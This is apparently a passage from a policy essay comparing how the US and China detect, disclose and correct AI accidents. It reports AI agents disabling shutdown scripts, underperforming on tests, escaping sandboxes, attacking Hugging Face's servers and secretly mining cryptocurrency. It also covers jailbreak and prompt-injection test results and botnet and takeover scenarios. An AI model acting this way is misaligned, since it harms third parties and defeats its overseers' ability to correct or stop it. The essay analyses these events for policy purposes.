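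In 2024 the committee wrote that it could not rule out a future AI that obtained outside resources, copied itself and sought power. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence, along with a principle of preventing loss of control. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, called this a "major leap" in official thinking, China Daily reported. Officials presented the third version on September 14, 2026, at a cybersecurity event in Jinan, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

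The latest version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), treats some of these dangers as having already happened. It describes models that disabled a shutdown script to continue a task, deliberately performed worse when they noticed a test, or broke out of a test environment into real systems to improve their scores. It also warns that an agent with a legitimate task might decide by itself to attack a computer network, and that the worst cases could cause widespread damage without warning.

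TC260 attributed these examples to industry reports and named no company. The last one closely matches OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, which had become public two months earlier. This is good evidence for one benefit of an American lead, because Chinese officials learned about a new kind of failure from an American accident before a comparable one was known to have happened in China. But describing a danger in a framework is a small first step, and the Soviet Union did little with the details it had about Three Mile Island.

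The framework is also not binding. The Carnegie Endowment regards it as a guide to how Chinese policymakers think and a possible preview of technical standards. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the CAC has not rushed to issue new binding laws since its rules on generative AI, and instead keeps its influence through yearly updates to the framework. In the 2026 version, innovation and development are still the top priority.

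China may later adopt binding AI safety rules. In November, AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) reported plans for standards covering AI from development through deployment, but gave no timetable. Rules for the development stage might cover internal tests, which could fill the biggest gap in the present system.

### China's safety researchers

Chinese scientists worried about losing control of AI before the government said much about it. Sheehan points to a 2021 paper co-written by Wen Gao, a computer scientist who has briefed the Politburo on AI. Gao and his co-authors argued that an AI able to improve itself could far surpass people, which would be catastrophic without enough countermeasures. Such concerns spread quickly after ChatGPT appeared. Leading Chinese scientists signed joint statements with Western colleagues, and at a summit in Seoul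 in May 2024, Zhipu, now called Z.ai, became the first Chinese company to sign a set of international safety commitments.

Sheehan also found that most of the technical safety research came from universities, and that China's leading AI companies published relatively little. This limits the shift in an important way, because safety researchers outside a company can't make it use any better tests they invent.

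In February 2025, several institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American safety institutes. Singer and colleagues found that it mainly represents China abroad and advises the government. Unlike the British institute, it does not test models itself. They thought its leading experts were genuinely worried about catastrophic risks, while the government probably supported the association mostly to gain a place in international discussions.

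Some of the association's members do test models, although Singer and colleagues say the quality of the tests is sometimes unclear. The most ambitious published example came from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, in July 2025. Its researchers tested 18 models from China and abroad in seven areas:

- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical weapons
- persuasion and manipulation
- deception and scheming
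- AI research without human control
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

The last four areas concern loss of control directly, so these tests are much more relevant to accident risk than the government's questions are. The researchers sorted the results into green, yellow and red zones. No model reached the red zone in any area, but several reasoning models were in the yellow zone for self-replication or deception. The laboratory published these results before the much more capable agents of 2026 appeared.

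Not all official experts share the alarm. According to AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted in late 2025 that very advanced AI might escape control, but ranked this a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. Events in 2026 have made that ranking look too low.

### What tests of Chinese models show

Anthropic reported that, as of 2025, only 3 of China's 13 top AI laboratories had published any safety evaluation results, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. The figure is now at least a year old and comes from a competitor. It also does not distinguish laboratories that tested their models carefully but kept the results private from those that never tested them.

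In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a trick for getting around a model's safeguards). The American models complied with 8%.

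The gap had not closed by 2026. Anthropic cites an independent assessment from April which found that Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, refused requests about weapons of mass destruction far less often than leading American models did. *Security Stress Test*, published by the research group FAR.AI, later found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro refused every harmful request that testers made directly. But unskilled attackers got around its safeguards 98% to 100% of the time, and a public jailbreak written for the previous model still worked unchanged.

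Several of these testers have a stake in the result. When CAISI published its DeepSeek findings, the US Commerce Secretary, whose department was promoting American AI, used them to declare that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". But DeepSeek publishes its models, so Chinese engineers could repeat the tests and expose a false result. Chinese testers have also found similar problems. The think tank that ranked loss of control low reported that most of the coding models it tested had inadequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

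These numbers measure how easily a person with bad intentions can get help from a model, which is more about misuse than accidents. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face although no malicious user had asked them to. A model could refuse every request for a bomb recipe and still attack a server while trying to get a better score. Concordia AI's results suggest that the two kinds of safety can change independently. AI Safety in China summarized the findings for early 2026 by saying that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating.

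One of CAISI's tests is more relevant to accident risk. Testers hid malicious instructions in material that AI agents would read while working for a user. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those using leading American models to follow the hidden instructions, and some sent fraudulent emails or stole passwords in the simulation. The test simulated an attack, but an agent that can't distinguish its user's instructions from other text it reads could also do harm when nobody is attacking it.

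The tests show that DeepSeek and Moonshot have released models with weak protection against misuse, which suggests that they spend less effort on safety before release than the leading American companies do. Whether their models are also more likely to cause accidents is much less certain.

### Chinese accidents that became public

Nobody publishes a systematic count of AI accidents in China. Three cases show how they can come to light.

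| Case | What happened | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi car, March 2025 | Three students died when a car hit a highway barrier seconds after its driver-assistance system warned of an obstacle | Posts online, then a statement from Xiaomi three days after the crash |
| Alibaba's ROME agent, 2025 | An agent in training opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used company chips to mine cryptocurrency | A technical paper by its developers |
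| Moonshot's Kimi K3, August 2026 | The model got past the controls of a British test environment | Foreign testers and the press |

The Xiaomi crash shows that publicity can lead to correction in China, although the car did not use frontier AI. Within three weeks, the industry ministry had told carmakers to stop exaggerating what their driver-assistance systems could do. Three deaths on a public highway would have been hard to hide, and the government had little reason to protect Xiaomi's advertising.

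The closest Chinese parallel to the American incidents of 2026 involved Alibaba's ROME agent, which mined cryptocurrency and connected to an outside machine without being told to do either. Alibaba's security systems detected unusual traffic from the training servers, and the researchers traced it to the agent. They described the episode frankly in their paper and apparently weren't punished for it. A Chinese developer can therefore disclose an embarrassing near miss, at least when it harmed no one outside the company.

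The Kimi K3 result came from Britain's AI Security Institute, which was running the model in its own sandbox, so Moonshot could not have kept it secret. None of the three cases became public through a Chinese regulator publishing a report it had received from a company.

### What a short list can mean

The Chinese record looks very short beside the American one, since OpenAI alone had listed 19 cases of misbehavior by mid-October 2026. Chinese companies may have had fewer accidents, perhaps because they run fewer agents or supervise them better. China's registration tests are unlikely to be the reason, since they focus on content and don't cover internal testing. The guidelines on agents might help in time, but officials issued them only in May.

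The weakness of Chinese systems is a more convincing explanation. In May 2026, after evaluating DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI estimated that the best Chinese models were about eight months behind the best American ones. On the tests DeepSeek itself chose, the gap had appeared to be about two months. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) reports that an American and British government analysis also found Chinese models well behind at cyberattacks. A model that is worse at hacking is less likely to break out of its sandbox, however badly its developer supervises it.

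This explanation can be tested. Most of the American incidents happened between May and July 2026, so if Chinese developers are eight months behind, similar incidents should become common in their laboratories between about January and March 2027. They could come later, because OpenAI's main attacker was an unreleased model and Chinese companies have fewer chips for running hundreds of agents at once. If Chinese agents become as capable as those American ones and the list of known Chinese incidents stays as short, concealment or poor detection will become a much more likely explanation.

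There is reason to suspect that some accidents are missing from the public record. Most leading Chinese laboratories had published no safety results in 2025, and under the reporting rules, information goes only to officials. Companies may also have failed to notice some accidents, since a developer with a small safety staff might never search its old records the way OpenAI did. Outsiders can't tell unnoticed accidents from concealed ones, although preventing concealment requires whistleblower protection, while catching unnoticed accidents requires better monitoring.

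The short list is therefore equally weak evidence that Chinese AI is safe and that there has been a large cover-up. There are some signs that the companies are paying more attention to safety. In autumn 2026, AI Safety in China reported that ByteDance had a new safety department and that Moonshot had taken steps to limit its models' usefulness for cyberattacks.

### Models that nobody can recall

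When OpenAI found out what its agents had done, it shut down the model mainly responsible. Moonshot could not have done the same with Kimi K3 after the British sandbox result in August. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (The Wire China, 2026) reports that Moonshot had published the model's parameters on July 16, so anyone with enough computing power could already have had a copy.

If a model turns out to delete files when it can't finish a task, a company that keeps it on its own servers can correct it once for everybody. If the company has published the model, it can release a better version, but people who have the old one may never hear about the fault, and others may have built their own products on it. TC260 lists this problem in its 2026 framework, noting that developers cannot update or repair every copy of an open model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also warns that nobody can contain such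 models after release, and recommends opening a model only with credible evidence that its developer can reduce the risks.

The size of the best models makes the problem a little easier. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Webster notes that the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. Many people will therefore use them through a hosting company, which could agree to take a dangerous version down. A government, a large company or a well-funded criminal group with its own computers could still run that version.

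Publishing a model also makes its faults much easier to find. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* points out that independent researchers can stress-test open models directly, without the developer's permission and even after the developer loses interest. TC260 similarly criticizes closed models because outsiders find their safety mechanisms hard to audit. Any well-equipped laboratory can query Kimi K3, whereas the three people who investigated OpenAI's attack could not query the main model involved.

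Open models can also help after an accident. Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to analyze the attack on its servers because American models with tighter restrictions were less useful.

But faults must also be corrected once they are found. The jailbreak that worked on DeepSeek V4 Pro was already public when DeepSeek released the model, and the company had not fixed the weakness. Outsiders had evidence of the problem because DeepSeek's models are open, but they had no power over the next release. The Chinese government can order a company not to publish a model, but so far it has let the leading open models go ahead.

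Webster suggests this is partly a deliberate bet. Chinese experts told him they expect American developers to encounter extraordinary dangers first, because American models are more advanced. Officials in Beijing could then block the next open release before a Chinese model became capable enough to pose the same dangers. The bet depends on the openness that Rice values, because Beijing can learn from an American accident only if someone discloses it.

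Whether a warning helps also depends on its timing. Moonshot published Kimi K3 on the same day that Hugging Face announced the attack, and weeks before OpenAI explained it in detail. Kimi K3 was probably not capable enough to repeat the attack, but if it had been, the warning would have come too late to inform the decision to publish it.

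## Accidents that cannot be corrected afterwards

Error correction protects people only if they survive the error and can still repair the damage. A country with excellent reporters and courts might find out exactly why an AI system failed, but that would do little good if the failure had already killed millions of people or nobody could shut the system down. This is the deepest objection to Rice's argument, because it applies even if democracies expose and fix mistakes as well as she believes.

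The idea that democracy's strength lies in correcting its mistakes is almost two centuries old. Alexis de Tocqueville, a French aristocrat who toured the United States in 1831, thought aristocracies were far more skilled at making laws than democracies. But he also wrote in *Democracy in America* that the Americans' great advantage was being able to "commit faults which they may afterward repair". This required a community that could endure bad laws for a while and wait "without destruction" for better ones. The United States of the 1830s met that condition, because a bad tariff did its damage over years and a later Congress could repeal it.

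### The confidence trap

In *The Confidence Trap*, the political theorist David Runciman (2013) studies how democracies got through seven crises between 1918 and 2008. He takes from Tocqueville the idea that democracies make more mistakes than other governments but also correct more of them. In early 1918, for example, many people in the West feared that elected politicians were no match for Germany's generals, but by the autumn the democracies were winning. Runciman argues that the democracies had made more mistakes during the war but, unlike Germany's military rulers, had not got stuck with them.

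A review in The Conversation quotes Runciman's summary of how this success can mislead people: "Democracies survive their mistakes. So the mistakes keep coming." After a democracy has survived several crises, its citizens start to believe that it can survive any crisis, and they put off dealing with the next one.

Runciman pointed out that in most past crises, a free press and the courts warned politicians while there was still time to change course. He doubted that this would always be true. With climate change, the warning could come 15 years late, because the effects lag so far behind the causes. In the worst moments of the 2008 financial crisis, governments had only hours to act, and an AI accident could leave them as little time.

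Runciman also thought that autocracies are often better at adapting in the moment, while democracies are better in the long run. This is a problem for Rice's argument if the accident happens quickly. But acting quickly helps only if the decision is right, and Runciman thought autocracies find it harder to back out of a bad one.

The same review says Runciman barely discusses how autocracies handle emergencies, and calls this "a fat flaw in the whole argument". The criticism is fair. Runciman gives good reasons to worry about complacency in democracies, but it is common elsewhere too. Soviet officials were complacent about Chernobyl's control rods, for example.

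### A model with invented numbers

A simple model shows how much depends on whether failures can be repaired. Suppose a country has N serious AI failures over some period. A share r of them are correctable, meaning that people who noticed the failure could still stop the harm from growing. The country corrects each of these in time with probability q. If every failure that it does not correct costs one unit, its expected loss is

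L = N(1 − qr).

Suppose an open system has ten failures and corrects 80% of the correctable ones, while a closed system has six and corrects 40%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

| Share of failures that are correctable (r) | Loss in the open system (N = 10, q = 0.8) | Loss in the closed system (N = 6, q = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3.6 |
| 0.9 | 2.8 | 3.84 |
| About 0.71 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
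| 0.5 | 6 | 4.8 |
| 0 | 10 | 6 |

The open system is safer when 10 − 8r is less than 6 − 2.4r, that is, when r, the share of failures that are correctable, is above about 0.71. If nine failures in ten are correctable, the open system is clearly safer. If only half are, the closed system is safer, even though it is half as good at correcting them. Even if the open system corrected every correctable failure, it would still be more dangerous than the closed one when r was below about 0.53.

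People disagree about whether a closed system has fewer failures in the first place. Tocqueville and Runciman both thought that democracies make more mistakes, and a strong state can stop a company from launching a dangerous product. But past technological disasters do not show that either kind of government generally prevents more accidents, and a closed system can look safer because it reports less. The result depends heavily on how many failures we assume the closed system has. If it had eight instead of six, the open one would be safer whenever r was above about 0.42. If both had ten, the open one would be safer for any r above zero.

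The model also overstates the advantage of openness because it counts every uncorrected failure as equally bad. In the row where r is 0.9, the open system averages 1 failure that nobody could have corrected and 1.8 that it could have corrected but didn't. The closed system averages 0.6 and 3.24. If an uncorrectable failure does ten times as much harm as the other kind, the open system's loss rises to 11.8 and the closed system's to only 9.24. With these numbers, the closed system is safer once an uncorrectable failure is more than 3.6 times as bad. A small share of irreversible accidents could therefore outweigh a large advantage in fixing ordinary ones, provided that the closed system has fewer irreversible accidents.

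### Eighteen months and five doublings

A failure may also be correctable, but only by a government that acts quickly. METR tracks AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months.

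The SAFE AI Act is a draft bill that would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed. At METR's rate, the length of task that models can handle would double five times in those 18 months, a 32-fold increase. If models could handle a one-day task when the bill passed, they could handle a task of more than six working weeks when those measures began.

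The factor of 32 is sensitive to the doubling time. According to METR (2026), the length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and at that rate it would grow only about sixfold in 18 months. The trend itself seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%, though the task lengths themselves were much less certain. A 10% error in the doubling time in either direction would put the 18-month factor between about 23 and 47.

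A factor of 32 is five doublings, and it is better understood as five steps in difficulty than as AI becoming 32 times as capable. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that each doubling was a roughly equal step in difficulty outside the range from 2 to 30 minutes. Within that range the steps were smaller, so going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

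Critics of these charts also say that real work is harder than METR's tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-based estimates with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. METR partly agrees, describing its tasks in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as much "cleaner" than real, economically valuable work. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models still fall short of people on tasks that require judgment and have no checkable answer.

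This is a good objection to using METR's chart to predict when AI will replace office workers. It is weaker for accidents like those of summer 2026, because it is possible to check whether an attempt to break into a server succeeded. An agent with poor judgment that is excellent at hacking could be more dangerous than one that is good at both.

Outsiders struggle to determine how fast AI is advancing, partly because the companies hold the best evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Naam called the redactions irresponsible. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. This worry is reasonable because Armstrong and colleagues found that a race can become more dangerous when teams know how capable their rivals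 are. But the redactions leave legislators without good evidence on how long they have to act.

China can write rules faster. It finalized its 2023 rules on generative AI in three months, which is less than one doubling time at the current rate. A slow legislature can partly make up for this by writing laws that don't go out of date. A rule that lets evaluators see whatever a company is currently building would still work after five doublings, when a list of approved tests might be useless.

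### The case that some accidents will be irreversible

In September 2026, Dario Amodei made one of the most specific forecasts of a very large AI accident. He wrote that a group of agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers that the attacker controls remotely. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expected it to grow as AI became more powerful.

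Amodei's forecast window runs from about March to September 2027. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027, most of its provisions would take effect more than half a year after the window closed. Amodei is well informed, but his forecast is a judgment rather than the result of a published calculation, and he offered it in support of his own plan to slow AI down.

The accident Amodei describes may not be irreversible. A few hundred billion dollars in damage is comparable to the cost of one or two of the worst American hurricanes, and the country recovered from those. Repair would be harder here, because engineers usually send out fixes over the internet, which the agents would control, and the agents could reinfect cleaned computers. Even ordinary malicious software can last for years. The Conficker worm appeared in 2008 and infected millions of computers, some of which still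 carried it ten years later. Amodei's botnet is therefore a borderline case, in which correction would be possible but slow and very expensive.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, draw a different line between survivable and irreversible catastrophes. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. They think people could probably survive even unprecedented catastrophes from AI-assisted war, terrorism or economic upheaval. They see the irreversible danger as an AI capable enough to take power from humanity permanently. Such an AI would be a black ball in Bostrom's sense.

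Scher and colleagues argue, in part, that developers have not solved easier problems. Engineers train a model and then discover what it does. They do not write its behavior line by line, so they cannot find a faulty line and change it. Current models cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts to stop them. Scher and colleagues expect much harder problems to appear only when AI is so capable that people could not recover from a failure. If they are right, practice on weaker models would not fully prepare anyone.

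Many researchers take the possibility seriously. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of people who had published at leading AI conferences. In it, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. These are opinions, and no accident of this kind has happened.

An accident of this kind would kill Americans and Chinese alike, whichever country it started in, and no inquiry would follow. The comparison between governments would therefore depend only on how well they prevent one. Scher and colleagues estimated that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. They therefore want the United States and China to lead an agreement that bans the largest training runs, with inspectors checking how each side uses its AI chips. They concede that this would create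 some risk of authoritarian abuse, and that the political will for it did not exist. Their plan would need strong central control in both countries, but each government would also have to reveal a great deal to the other, which is harder for a government used to secrecy.

### The case for gradual failures and resilience

Other researchers expect AI's effects to arrive slowly enough for people to respond. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI's capabilities will keep improving quickly, but argue that AI can transform society only as fast as people and organizations change. AI may find new medicines quickly, for example, but clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet.

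If they are right, most failures will be correctable. A hospital that adopts an AI system one ward at a time can find a fault in the first ward and stop the rollout there. In the model, r would be high, and the open system would have the advantage.

The argument works better for harm that depends on customers adopting AI than for accidents that start inside a developer. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers without Hugging Face having to adopt them first. Organizations may also be adopting AI faster than is safe. *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, December 2026), warns that AI is becoming part of the core functioning of American critical infrastructure faster than people can guard against the risks.

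Kapoor and colleagues want many kinds of defense besides slowness, and they call resilience the most neglected. Resilience is the ability to keep going during a failure and recover from it. Suppose an AI agent wipes the records of every hospital in a city. If the hospitals keep copies that are not connected to any network, and nurses have practiced working on paper, patients will face a week of disrupted care. Without those precautions, the same fault will kill some patients, and the records will be lost permanently.

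Resilience can therefore turn an uncorrectable failure into a correctable one. In the model, raising r from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the open system's loss from 6 to 2.8, but cuts the closed system's loss only from 4.8 to 3.84. The open system gains more because it is better at correcting failures when it has the chance. A democracy that relies on correcting its mistakes therefore has an especially strong reason to invest in backups.

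Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which is a practical reason not to rely entirely on controlling them. Backups and manual controls work whether the dangerous model came from California or Hangzhou, and whether or not anyone can recall it. The idea now has some funding. Woollaston (2026) reports in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI".

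A country's resilience is easy to overestimate. The United States ranked first on an index of pandemic preparedness in 2019 and then lost more than a million people to Covid. Resilience also has limits, since offline records would help a hospital through a botnet attack but would be little use against the superintelligence that worries Scher and colleagues.

### What near misses can prevent

Defenders of openness can reply that the model treats the number of failures as fixed, although people can learn from a known failure and prevent later ones. In the row where half the failures are correctable, the open system loses 6 and the closed one 4.8. If lessons from early near misses prevented more than two of the open system's ten failures, the open system would be safer. On this view, early disclosure matters most for preventing an accident that nobody could correct.

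The attack on Hugging Face provides some evidence that disclosing a near miss can lead to a plan for preventing accidents. Because the details became public, Amodei could study a rival company's failure and respond to it. He wrote that every frontier company should act as if the attack had happened to it, and he proposed a plan that includes outside evaluators, whom he compared to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. If OpenAI and Hugging Face had both kept quiet, he would have had one less reason to propose it. It is too early to know whether the plan will prevent any accidents.

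The reply holds only if near misses come before the disaster and resemble it. That is plausible for the botnet, since the agents of 2026 had already worked together to attack other people's computers. It is less plausible for an AI that can tell when people are testing it and behaves well until they can no longer stop it. Such an AI might produce no near misses, so an open society would have nothing to disclose.

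People also have to respond to the warning. Insiders had warnings before Three Mile Island, Fukushima and the 737 MAX crashes, but the accidents happened anyway. Runciman's argument suggests that a long series of harmless near misses could make things worse, because people may conclude that AI accidents are always harmless. Amodei saw the same danger when he wrote that it is easy to dismiss the attack on Hugging Face because no one was hurt.

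Runciman called it "the ultimate form of complacency" to think that only a moderately bad political crisis would make governments act, because nobody can make sure that a crisis stays moderate. The same objection applies to people who might conclude this about AI accidents.

Governments can learn some lessons without an accident. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government has for years required insurers to estimate what hypothetical terrorist attacks would cost, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Officials could use such estimates to identify which power grids or hospitals would take longest to recover, and strengthen those first. The estimates would cover only accidents that somebody had thought of.
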